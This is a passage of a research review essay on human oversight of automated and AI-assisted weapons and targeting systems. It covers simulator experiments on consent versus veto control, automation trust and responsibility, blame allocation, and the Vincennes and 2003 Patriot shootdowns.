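The same distraction is harmful under consent if the strike was valid, because the drone then misses a target it should have hit.

| What happens if the operator is distracted | Valid strike | Cancelled strike |
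|---|---|---|
| Drone needs consent | Target missed | Target spared |
| Drone fires unless vetoed | Target destroyed on time | Target destroyed by mistake |

A veto system can handle more targets correctly than a consent system and still kill more of the wrong people. In an invented example, commanders cancel five of 100 planned strikes, and the operator is distracted during 20 of the 100, including one of the cancelled five. When paying attention, the operator stops three of the other four cancelled strikes and lets one through. Under consent, that one cancelled strike goes ahead and 19 valid ones don't, so 80 of the 100 targets are handled correctly. Under veto, 98 are handled correctly because every valid strike goes ahead, but two cancelled strikes also go ahead, twice as many as under consent.

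More generally, if a share *q* of planned strikes is wrong and the operator is distracted for a share *d* of all strikes, switching from consent to veto adds *qd* wrong strikes and saves (1 − *q*)*d* valid ones. The switch therefore looks worthwhile whenever most planned strikes are valid, unless a wrong strike counts for much more than a missed one. This calculation assumes that operators are distracted equally often under both arrangements and check equally well when they are not distracted, which only an experiment can test.

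The MIT results were broadly similar. The veto version did best on several performance measures, but its drones mistakenly destroyed more friendly targets. The computer checked only whether a drone was in the right place at the right time. The operator still had to judge whether a strike remained appropriate, but if a busy operator failed to do so, the strike went ahead anyway.

The version that suggested delays did worst, which Mitchell and colleagues had not expected. Its display of future busy periods led operators to try to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once, and the effort overwhelmed them. Even sound advice can therefore distract operators from the targets. But these suggestions concerned timing, so the result doesn't show that people handle recommendations to strike worse than a veto.

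The sample is too small to settle much. Each of the 12 participants used only one of the four versions, so about three people used each, and one careless participant could have produced much of the difference in friendly targets destroyed. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or members of an officer training programme, which makes the sample more relevant than most.

In a later master's thesis, *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, Reynolds (2009) had pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human-factors background operate a simulated drone under consent or exception. Neither the type of automation nor the participants' background significantly affected performance, workload or awareness of the situation. A null result in a student project is weak evidence that the two arrangements are equivalent, but it does suggest that any difference is not large enough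 for every experiment to detect.

### Pilots who release the weapon and pilots who watch

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, went further and removed the veto in one of three conditions. Twelve pilots flew a simulated aircraft along a set path, corrected faults on a panel of lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. In the first condition, they did everything by hand. In the second, the computer found and identified each target, and the pilot checked its choice of weapon and decided whether to release it. In the third, the computer also released the weapon, and the pilots only had to report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

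Pilots followed the flight path most closely when the computer did all the targeting, less closely when they controlled the release, and least closely when they worked by hand. (The article gives average errors of 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones, which would mean the reverse, so the two numbers are probably swapped.) But pilots responded to faults on the panel faster when they controlled the release (3.28 seconds on average) than when the computer fired (3.81 seconds).

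Hancock concludes that the results support leaving the final release to pilots, but the experiment provides little evidence for this. The conclusion relies on a half-second difference in a side task, and neither automated condition differed significantly from manual flying on that measure. Full automation also gave the better flying. There may still be good reasons to leave the release to pilots.

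In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of six targets. Targeting was close to perfect when pilots controlled the release, so they apparently caught most of these errors before firing. When the computer fired by itself, pilots still noticed its errors and reported them accurately, but only after the weapon had gone, when their reports could help an investigator but not protect anyone on the ground.

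Hancock had also expected pilots to find full automation more stressful, because it left them with responsibility but no control. Their ratings of workload and mood did not show this. The trials lasted six minutes at most, and the targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, so pilots had little reason to feel responsible. Most pilots were also unfamiliar with advanced automation, and their experience ranged from under 100 flying hours to 5,500.

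### What people lose when they only watch

The pilots stayed alert for six minutes, with a target about every minute. Over longer periods, people who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. When it fails, they notice late or cannot work out what to do. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

The usual explanation is a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness involves perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. An officer supervising a strike system might see a truck on the screen (perception) without realising that it has left the launch site (comprehension) or that it will reach a village before the missile arrives (anticipation). This can happen even when the display contains all of this information.

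Endsley and Kiris tested the explanation in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system, an early form of AI, partly automated. After the system failed, people took longer to make decisions on their own, and these delays were associated with poor situation awareness. How much control people had kept while the system worked made a considerable difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. People who watch a system choose a route can follow along without working out how the parts of the route fit together, as they would if they had to choose it themselves.

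*Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris as real cases in which operators could neither work out why their systems had failed nor fix them. The paper argues that AI makes this problem more urgent because the tasks people hand over are more complex. That seems plausible for targeting, because an officer who can take over a jammed camera mount can hardly take over from a classifier that has compared thousands of images.

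*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) is based on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which combined 18 experiments on different amounts of automation. The experiments used very different tasks, so Onnasch and others ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated the rank correlation between the amount of automation and the quality of the results. This correlation runs from −1 (more automation is always worse) to +1 (always better).

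| Measure | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload people report | −0.24 (less work) |

Automation helped while it worked, but the more of it people had, the worse they did when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The benefit is better established than the harm, since 16 experiments measured routine performance but only nine measured performance after a breakdown. The finding that more automation reduced situation awareness only just reached statistical significance, and two of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found that more automation improved it.

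The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses an action. In those experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 figure has attracted much attention, but the results listed for the individual experiments suggest that only two of the six contributed to it. This is enough to justify studying the step from analysing information to choosing an action more closely, but too little evidence to base a policy on.

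If the boundary is real, software that recommends a strike is on the same side as a weapon that fires by itself, because both have already chosen an action. Software that marks a truck as a possible launcher and leaves the officer to decide what to do about it would be on the safer side. The earlier finding that people over-rely more on aids that recommend actions is consistent with this boundary. Debates about autonomous weapons usually draw the line elsewhere, between systems that recommend a strike and systems that carry one out.

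In this part of the meta-analysis, "failure" meant only that the automation broke down completely and the person had to do the job by hand. A targeting system that keeps working but identifies the wrong truck is more dangerous than one that stops, because everyone can see when a system has stopped.

### Slower to act, but more trusting

Griffiths and colleagues ran one of the more recent tests, with 204 university students acting as air traffic controllers. They had to spot pairs of aircraft that would come too close and send one of the two higher. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs on converging paths at the same height and left the decision to them. For the other half, it moved the aircraft by itself. Both versions missed six of the 30 dangerous pairs, and the students had to catch those themselves.

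Students whose software acted by itself took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it had missed, but they did not miss significantly more of these conflicts themselves. The delay supports part of the lumberjack effect. Twelve seconds might not matter to a planner choosing the next day's targets, but it would use up 40% of a 30-second countdown.

The study's findings on trust also differ from the survey evidence. War-college officers and the young adults in Biester's experiment reported less trust in autonomous systems after reading about them. Griffiths and colleagues' students reported more trust in the software that acted, by nearly one standard deviation. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the students had used the software for an hour and a half and no one's life depended on it. But they do suggest that people who distrust autonomous systems they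 have only read about may lose that distrust after a few sessions with one that mostly works.

Part of the difference in trust probably comes from the kinds of mistake the students saw. The software that acted never took a wrong action, but it sometimes failed to act. The software that highlighted pairs also marked 18 near-misses that needed no action, so more than 40% of its highlights were in effect false alarms, though the students had been told to expect them. Students using the highlighting software also intervened needlessly more often than the other group. Moving an aircraft by mistake only wastes a little fuel, but the equivalent error with a weapon would be an unjustified strike.

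For the same reason, the study is better evidence about missed threats than about wrong attacks. The students had to notice that the software had failed to act, as an officer must when a system overlooks a launcher. They did not have to stop it from doing something harmful, which is what most rules on autonomous weapons expect of a human supervisor.

Trust also did not predict performance consistently. In an earlier experiment by the same research group with 102 students, people were slower to step in when their trust rose above their own average, particularly if they trusted the software a lot to begin with. In the 2025 study, rising trust made people 1.36 times more likely to catch a missed conflict across both groups combined, but made no detectable difference among those whose software acted by itself. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may sometimes mean that people have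 learned to predict where the software fails. If so, a commander could not tell from a trust questionnaire whether a crew had become complacent or had learned to anticipate the software's failures.

Workload predicted failures better. For each point that people rated their workload above their own average, on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed. The earlier experiment found no such effect, so this result also needs replication. But it runs against the common worry that people fail as supervisors mainly because they have too little to do.

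### When advice works like a command

All of these studies treat the machine's authority as something set by its software. Strickland and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, asked whether an aid that only advises can still determine the decision. Participants judged whether aircraft were on course for a conflict, with no aid, an aid that was right 75% of the time, or one that was right 95% of the time. They always gave the answer themselves.

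People were more accurate with an aid than without one when its advice was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Both effects were larger with the more reliable aid, which people also said they trusted more. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid. Someone who has to veto a machine's decision before a countdown ends may therefore run out of time.

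To find out how the advice affected decisions, the researchers fitted a mathematical model that treats each decision as a race. While a person studies the screen, evidence builds up for "conflict" and for "no conflict", and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Advice can affect the race in two ways. It can hold back the answer it contradicts, in which case the person still needs evidence from the screen to decide. Or it can push the answer it recommends towards the threshold, just as evidence from the screen does.

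An earlier experiment, *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, had pointed to the first route. Its 24 participants made 2,400 decisions each, some of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. In the 2023 experiment, people mostly treated the 75% aid as an adviser, but the advice of the 95% aid fed directly into their decisions. This direct effect varied from person to person and tended to be stronger in those who said they trusted the aid more.

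This is some of the best evidence that stated trust and reliance can be linked, at least when the questions concern an aid that people have just used. The West Point study, which asked about AI in general, found no link. The finding also means that "human in the loop" can describe two different arrangements. An officer who approves strikes from a mediocre classifier may be making the decision with some help, but with an excellent classifier the officer may have handed over part of the decision without any change in procedure.

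Relying more on the more accurate aid need not be a mistake. In 1,000 decisions, an aid that is 75% accurate gives wrong advice 250 times, and one that is 95% accurate gives it 50 times. People would have to follow the better aid's wrong advice more than five times as often to act on more of its errors. The danger comes when the aid is used in conditions unlike those in which its accuracy was measured, such as in a new region or against an enemy that has learned to disguise its vehicles. People may then keep relying on it as if it were still 95% accurate.

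The model fits choices and response times, but nobody can observe evidence accumulating directly, and another explanation might fit the same data. The simpler finding, that a more reliable aid changed both right and wrong decisions more, doesn't depend on the model.

### Pilots with several drones

Advice and vetoes both become harder to manage when one person supervises several machines. The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct drones known as collaborative combat aircraft, and its researchers tested whether one faulty drone would make pilots distrust the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, led by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. They had to report odd behaviour and choose one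 drone to strike a target on the ground.

Each pilot flew six scenarios, and in four of them one drone made errors. The pilots went on trusting the drones that worked, with no significant sign of the effect found in earlier laboratory studies, in which an unreliable component lowered trust in the whole system. The faulty drone did increase their mental workload. The researchers also gave the drones different names and described them as having different capabilities, to help pilots tell them apart, but this made no significant difference.

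Lyons sees the result as a reason to test theories on real operators as well as students, and says other researchers need to replicate it. With 13 pilots, a modest loss of trust in the other drones could easily have gone undetected.

Pilots are also right to keep trusting the other drones only if the drones' faults are independent. A damaged sensor on one drone is little reason to doubt the rest. But if a drone misidentifies a truck because of an error in software that all four share, the pilot should trust the others less, however well they have behaved so far. Drones of the same type often share software, so continuing to trust the others could be a serious mistake in real flight, even though it looked like good judgement in the simulator.

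A swarm would also have far more than four drones. In the MIT experiment, operators losing track of events caused the most delay in both the quiet and the busy session. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there must be a firm upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. Better software can shorten the time needed to give an order, but the operator still has to know what is going on.

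Beyond that limit, the supervisor can't check every strike. Suppose that 20 drones each propose a strike every five minutes and that the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check one. Each minute then brings four proposed strikes, which take 80 seconds to check, so at least a quarter go unchecked even if the supervisor is fully alert and well trained. If the drones need consent, the unchecked strikes wait, and the supervisor will feel pressure to approve them faster. If the drones fire unless vetoed, the unchecked strikes go ahead.

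### From the simulator to a real strike

Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students, which is a common objection to this research. Three used experts and found no apparent difference in the trade-off between routine performance and failure, but three experiments are too few to rule one out. The MIT and Air Force studies recruited people with relevant backgrounds, but only 25 between them.

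The frequency of failure may matter more. The air traffic software missed one conflict in five, and Hancock's computer got one target in six wrong. Militaries would probably not keep a system that failed so often, and people find it harder to stay alert for rare failures than for common ones. Hancock says real targeting is much closer to a test of sustained attention than his experiment was. In this respect, simulators probably make human oversight look better than it would be over a long deployment. But an officer who knows that people will die may watch more carefully than a student earning course credit.

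People in simulators also find out when they have failed. In the air traffic task, an alarm sounded if two aircraft came too close, so students could learn what the software tended to miss. A targeting crew may never get such a signal, so their trust in the system can keep rising.

Jamieson and Skraaning argue, more fundamentally, that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers can't reliably infer from experiments on simple systems how people will perform in complex ones. A strike involves intelligence staff, lawyers, commanders and operators, any of whom might catch an error or assume that someone else already has. None of the experiments here included that chain of people.

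The doubt applies most to the sizes of the effects. There is no reason to expect that an officer would be close to 12.1 seconds slower with an autonomous weapon. The doubt applies much less to what happens when nobody responds, because that depends on how the system is built and would be the same for a student, a fighter pilot or a general. A military would also need to know how often its own operators will fail to respond in time, and the experiments can't yet show that.

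## Experiments on who feels and is held responsible

An operator is supposed to be able to answer for a strike, even if they rarely catch the machine's errors. Reaction times and error counts don't measure whether operators feel responsible, because an officer can respond promptly to every countdown and still feel that the machine made the decision.

Suppose an officer approves the strike on the truck, which turns out to have been carrying water. This raises three separate questions: whether the officer feels responsible, whether commanders, the public or the driver's family blame the officer, and whether the officer could have changed the outcome with the time and evidence available. The answers can differ. An officer who had three seconds and one blurred image may feel terrible about a strike that nobody in that position could have prevented, while another who had an hour to check may feel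 that the software made the decision.

Feeling responsible matters partly because it may affect how carefully people check an AI's output. Dobos and colleagues describe a pessimistic view in which soldiers who can blame their technology have less incentive to avoid mistakes. This view is right only if working with an AI makes soldiers feel less responsible and that feeling changes what they do.

### Belgian cadets as drone operators

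The most direct military evidence comes from a group based partly at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only some of the situations were morally challenging. The cadets completed one block of trials without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI.

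In the morally challenging situations, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone. The conservative AI had this effect too, so it cannot be explained only by cadets distancing themselves from an AI that urged them to attack.

The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. People may not report this feeling honestly, so psychologists often measure it indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People judge the delay shorter when they acted voluntarily than when they were passive, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

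The group's earlier pilot experiment, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), used a strike task. Its 31 cadets saw a radar display with 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of trials, an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but might also kill allies nearby. For example, if 20 allies were close enough to have a 40% chance of dying, an attack would kill eight on average, so holding fire was better because only five would die. Depending on the block, cadets had only a basic visual guide, a scale that also showed the risk to allies, or a yes-or-no recommendation based on expected allied deaths. After confirming each decision, they heard the tone and estimated the delay.

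The actual delay averaged 500 milliseconds. The published scores imply that the cadets' estimates averaged about 381 milliseconds in morally challenging trials and 353 when an attack put no allies at risk. By this measure, they felt less agency when the choice was morally difficult, whereas the 2025 experiment found a stronger sense of agency in such situations. In the pilot, difficult decisions also took about twice as long as risk-free ones (4.6 seconds against 2.3), which may have affected how the cadets judged the delay. Because the conflicting results remain unexplained, intentional binding is currently a poor guide to how people experience lethal decisions.

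The cadets' direct ratings are more consistent. The table includes a later experiment with 36 cadets and officers, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

| Experiment | Help available | Felt responsibility (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pilot | Basic visual guide | 84 |
| 2023 pilot | Guide and risk scale | 72 |
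| 2023 pilot | Guide and recommendation | 59 |
| 2025 time-pressure experiment | No AI | 75 |
| 2025 time-pressure experiment | AI recommendation | 69 |

Felt responsibility fell by 25 points in the pilot but by only six in the later experiment. This may be partly because cadets in the pilot gave one rating at the end of each block of 45 decisions, while participants in the later experiment gave a rating after every decision, once they had seen its outcome. An officer might accept responsibility for each strike but, looking back over a shift, give the software more of the credit or blame. Time pressure had an even smaller effect than AI. Ratings averaged 71 when participants had four seconds to decide and 73 when they had 15.

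All of these averages are well above zero, so participants still felt largely responsible. In the pilot, the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was not statistically significant, so the result shows that help reduced felt responsibility, but not that the recommendation reduced it more than the risk scale did.

There is less evidence that this feeling changed how the cadets acted. In the pilot, the amount of help had no significant effect on how often they attacked. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar task with cadets and officers, comes closer to testing this because some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, and time pressure did not increase this effect. They also felt less responsible with AI, particularly under time pressure. But the two effects could have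 occurred without one causing the other.

Participants in the same experiment seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. That is encouraging, but the mistakes were obvious, and an officer who doesn't notice an error has no reason to readjust.

The morally challenging scenarios may also have been less balanced than the researchers intended. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers reviewed the candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked. The officers chose to attack 20% of the time, which the researchers interpret as hesitation. If that figure refers to the 15 scenarios they kept, four of the five officers would have held fire in every one, which seems closer to agreement than to hesitation.

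### What the measures of agency leave out

Intentional binding concerns the link between pressing a key and hearing a tone less than a second later, whereas the effects of a strike may come minutes after approval and out of the officer's sight. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a theoretical paper, separates agency over a decision from agency over the action and over its outcome. It predicts that AI suggestions will weaken people's sense of having made the decision but will not change measures based on outcomes. If so, an officer could feel fully in control of pressing the "approve" button but feel that the choice to press it came from elsewhere.

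The pilot results fit this prediction, since help from the system lowered the cadets' ratings of responsibility but had no detectable effect on intentional binding. But with 31 cadets, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Giving a rating also has no consequences for the participant. Answering for a real strike may mean reporting one's own suspected mistake, asking for the footage again or explaining the decision to an investigator. None of the Belgian experiments measured whether people who felt less responsible were less willing to do these things.

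Neither measure shows how much control a person had. Participants in the Belgian tasks felt less responsible when an AI advised them, even though they made the final decision in every task, with or without advice.

### Influence that people do not feel

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, varied how much authority people had in a simulation of hospital triage during a pandemic. Seven health professionals sent patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds for everyone. They worked first with software that advised them, then with software that took the routine cases and left the moral dilemmas to them, and finally with software that made every decision while they watched.

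When the software advised them, the professionals could reject any recommendation, and they felt responsible for the patients and in control. Yet many of them said that when the software disagreed with their first opinion, they took this as a sign to change it. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The professionals had misunderstood the source of the advice, which came from ten people with no medical expertise.

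When the professionals shared the cases with the software, their average agreement that they felt responsible for patients' well-being fell slightly, from 4.58 to 4.16 out of 5. When the software made all the decisions, they were uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for them. The researchers call this arrangement "supervised autonomy", but the professionals were out of the loop because they could not overrule the software while it was running.

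The professionals had nevertheless influenced the software's decisions. Before the task, they had answered questions about whether to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender or family situation, and the software adjusted each patient's score accordingly. Under its scoring rule, a patient with average symptoms who matched two of a professional's chosen priorities could qualify for intensive care instead of a ward. None of the professionals experienced these answers as a form of control.

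Similarly, a commander who sets the area, time and target types for an autonomous weapon may determine who dies but feel little connection to any particular strike. Seven people are too few to estimate how common this reaction is. They also used the three arrangements in the same order, so fatigue or familiarity may have affected their answers.

*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with 274 people, tested a situation closer to that of a nominal approver. Participants monitored an autonomous drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible responses. A support system left different groups with six, four, two or one of those responses. People with only one option still had to click it. The paper recommends that designers discourage overseers from treating an AI as a moral agent, and give them the knowledge and causal influence that moral responsibility requires.

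### Does the human absorb the blame?

Critics of nominal oversight fear that people will blame the human even when the machine in effect made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises the idea as placing excessive responsibility on the nearest human operator.

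Many people are willing to judge a machine's decision morally, so some of the blame may fall on the machine rather than on humans or on nobody. *AI in the Sky* (Malle et al., 2019) described an AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot that had to choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and cancelling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. When the decision was the AI's, 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about it. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later summary of this research, reports that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents when asked how those agents should decide.

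The difference in blame between humans and machines depended on whether they launched or cancelled the strike. Malle and colleagues argue that this is because people more readily see a human pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, that can justify a decision. That could protect a human approver who followed procedure from blame. But each agent in these surveys decided alone, so the results can't show how people divide blame between a machine and its overseer.

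Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany divide blame. In their scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human for some participants and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for others.

Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in each country. (The article later states that people partly excuse commanders who work with a machine, but its results show the opposite.) The general had ordered a different attack and had no chance to stop this one, so the finding supports the idea that blame can move to a human who did not control the decision.

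Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but their average rating for the AI was still above the midpoint of the scale. They also held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb. The average rating for the general and pilot together was about the same whether the pilot was human or AI, as if part of a roughly fixed amount of responsibility had shifted from the pilot to the general.

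Outside the military, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also found that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when that human's teammate was an AI rather than another person. In the survey by Zwald and colleagues, by contrast, people blamed a drone operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

The findings may conflict because they rest on different comparisons. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, a general who relied on a machine received more blame than one with a human subordinate, but less than a person who carried out the killing directly. Handing a decision to a machine could therefore bring someone more blame than handing it to another person, but less than making it themselves. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation might be blamed less than one who chose the target unaided, but still more than the approving officer's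 actual control would justify.

The answer options in a study also matter when measuring blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to an AI and when they cannot. Kneer and Christen's participants could blame the AI pilot, but a machine can't go to prison or pay compensation. If an inquiry considers only the humans involved, the blame that participants gave the AI might move to the general, to the manufacturer or to nobody. A questionnaire that lets people blame the machine may therefore underestimate how much blame the human would receive in practice.

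Whether the extra blame is misplaced is partly a moral question. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is unjust to hold commanders responsible for a weapon whose choices they do not control, just as it is unjust to hold parents responsible for children who have left their care. On this view, people who blame the general are unfairly filling a "responsibility gap". Other philosophers reply that someone who supervises or deploys such a system takes on responsibility for what it does. Kneer and Christen's participants seem closer to the second view, but a survey can't show which view is right. The answer also depends on what the general knew. A general who sends out a weapon knowing it is unpredictable can deserve blame for that decision, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular strike.

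None of these blame experiments tested the central case of the crumple-zone claim, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without a real chance to assess it. Researchers could describe the same mistaken strike on a truck to every participant and vary only the time and information the officer had. In one version, the officer has ten minutes and that morning's footage of the truck. In the other, the officer has three seconds and a label on a screen. If observers blame both officers equally, the hurried officer is absorbing blame for a decision that the machine in effect made. If they blame the hurried officer much less, they can recognise when human control is only nominal. Outside an experiment, people may not know how much time or information the officer had, because a report that "an officer approved the strike" would be true in both cases.

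## Reports from weapons and targeting systems in use

Official inquiries into mistaken attacks can establish how much time and information an officer had. They also cover conditions that the experiments left out, such as crews fearing for their lives and decisions divided among a chain of people. The fullest inquiries concern air-defence systems used in 1988 and 2003, which followed programmed rules and did not learn from data. The AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza and the United States has used in Iran are more relevant to current debates, but much of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous sources and official statements.

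### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles towards them. The airliner had just left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

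| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude recorded by Aegis | Events in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Another operator sees a military transponder code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand in reply |
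| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain had planned to fire at this distance but waits |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The air-warfare officer hears repeated reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The missiles leave the ship |

The airliner climbed the whole time and sent only a code that civilian aircraft use. The military code probably came from another plane. When the operator selected the airliner on the screen, the device that reads transponder codes did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the device kept receiving signals from near the airfield, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

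The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the console of the sailor who made them showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The air-warfare officer passed the reports to the captain without checking the altitude on the console directly in front of him, and later testified that he had trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching large screens that could not show altitude.

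Checking the altitude would have taken seconds, but the crew's other checks were poor. They had a timetable of commercial flights, but this flight had left 27 minutes late. They sent several radio warnings, which the pilots probably did not hear because they were busy with the climb. No friendly aircraft was close enough to identify the plane by sight. The captain learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before deciding to fire, and had under a minute to decide once the aircraft was about ten miles away. A superior officer on another ship agreed to the attack but had no live data to verify the report of an F-14.

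A nearby ship, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. It was therefore possible to judge the situation correctly at the time, although the aircraft was not heading for the *Sides*.

Before the shootdown, Aegis supplied the plane's correct altitude, speed and code, and the crew had to work out what these meant. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The shootdown is often used as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct answer, but the inquiry does not support the version in Kahn and colleagues' West Point article, in which Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output.

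The crew's mistake was therefore only partly algorithm aversion. They disregarded a correct altitude reading, but they also believed a misleading signal, the stray military code, and officers relied on each other. An experiment in which one machine gives one recommendation cannot reproduce this combination.

The inquiry's reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been decisive. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and not answering. All of them thought the captain's decision was reasonable given what the crew had reported. Crist censured the air-warfare officer for not checking the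 information, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units mistakenly fired on two coalition jets and killed three aircrew.

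On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world, not just Iraq's, and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The Patriot unit could have queried a second transponder code, but nobody had loaded it. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters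 only by radio through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of other air traffic.

If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias, the crew may not have been biased, since they had almost no contrary evidence available.

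After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before anyone fired. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this led to the next accident. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

On 2 April, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The human step that commanders had added made it harder to remember what the system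 would do next.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary from US Central Command. In it, two Patriot units and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile, grew more confident because they agreed, and the command centre ordered the launch. If this version is right, people deliberately acted on a wrong classification, which is over-reliance as the experiments define it, whereas in Hawley's account nobody had yet decided to fire. In either case, the two units' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software.

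The two accounts also differ on the consequences. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement. Both could be true if the Army did not follow the recommendation.

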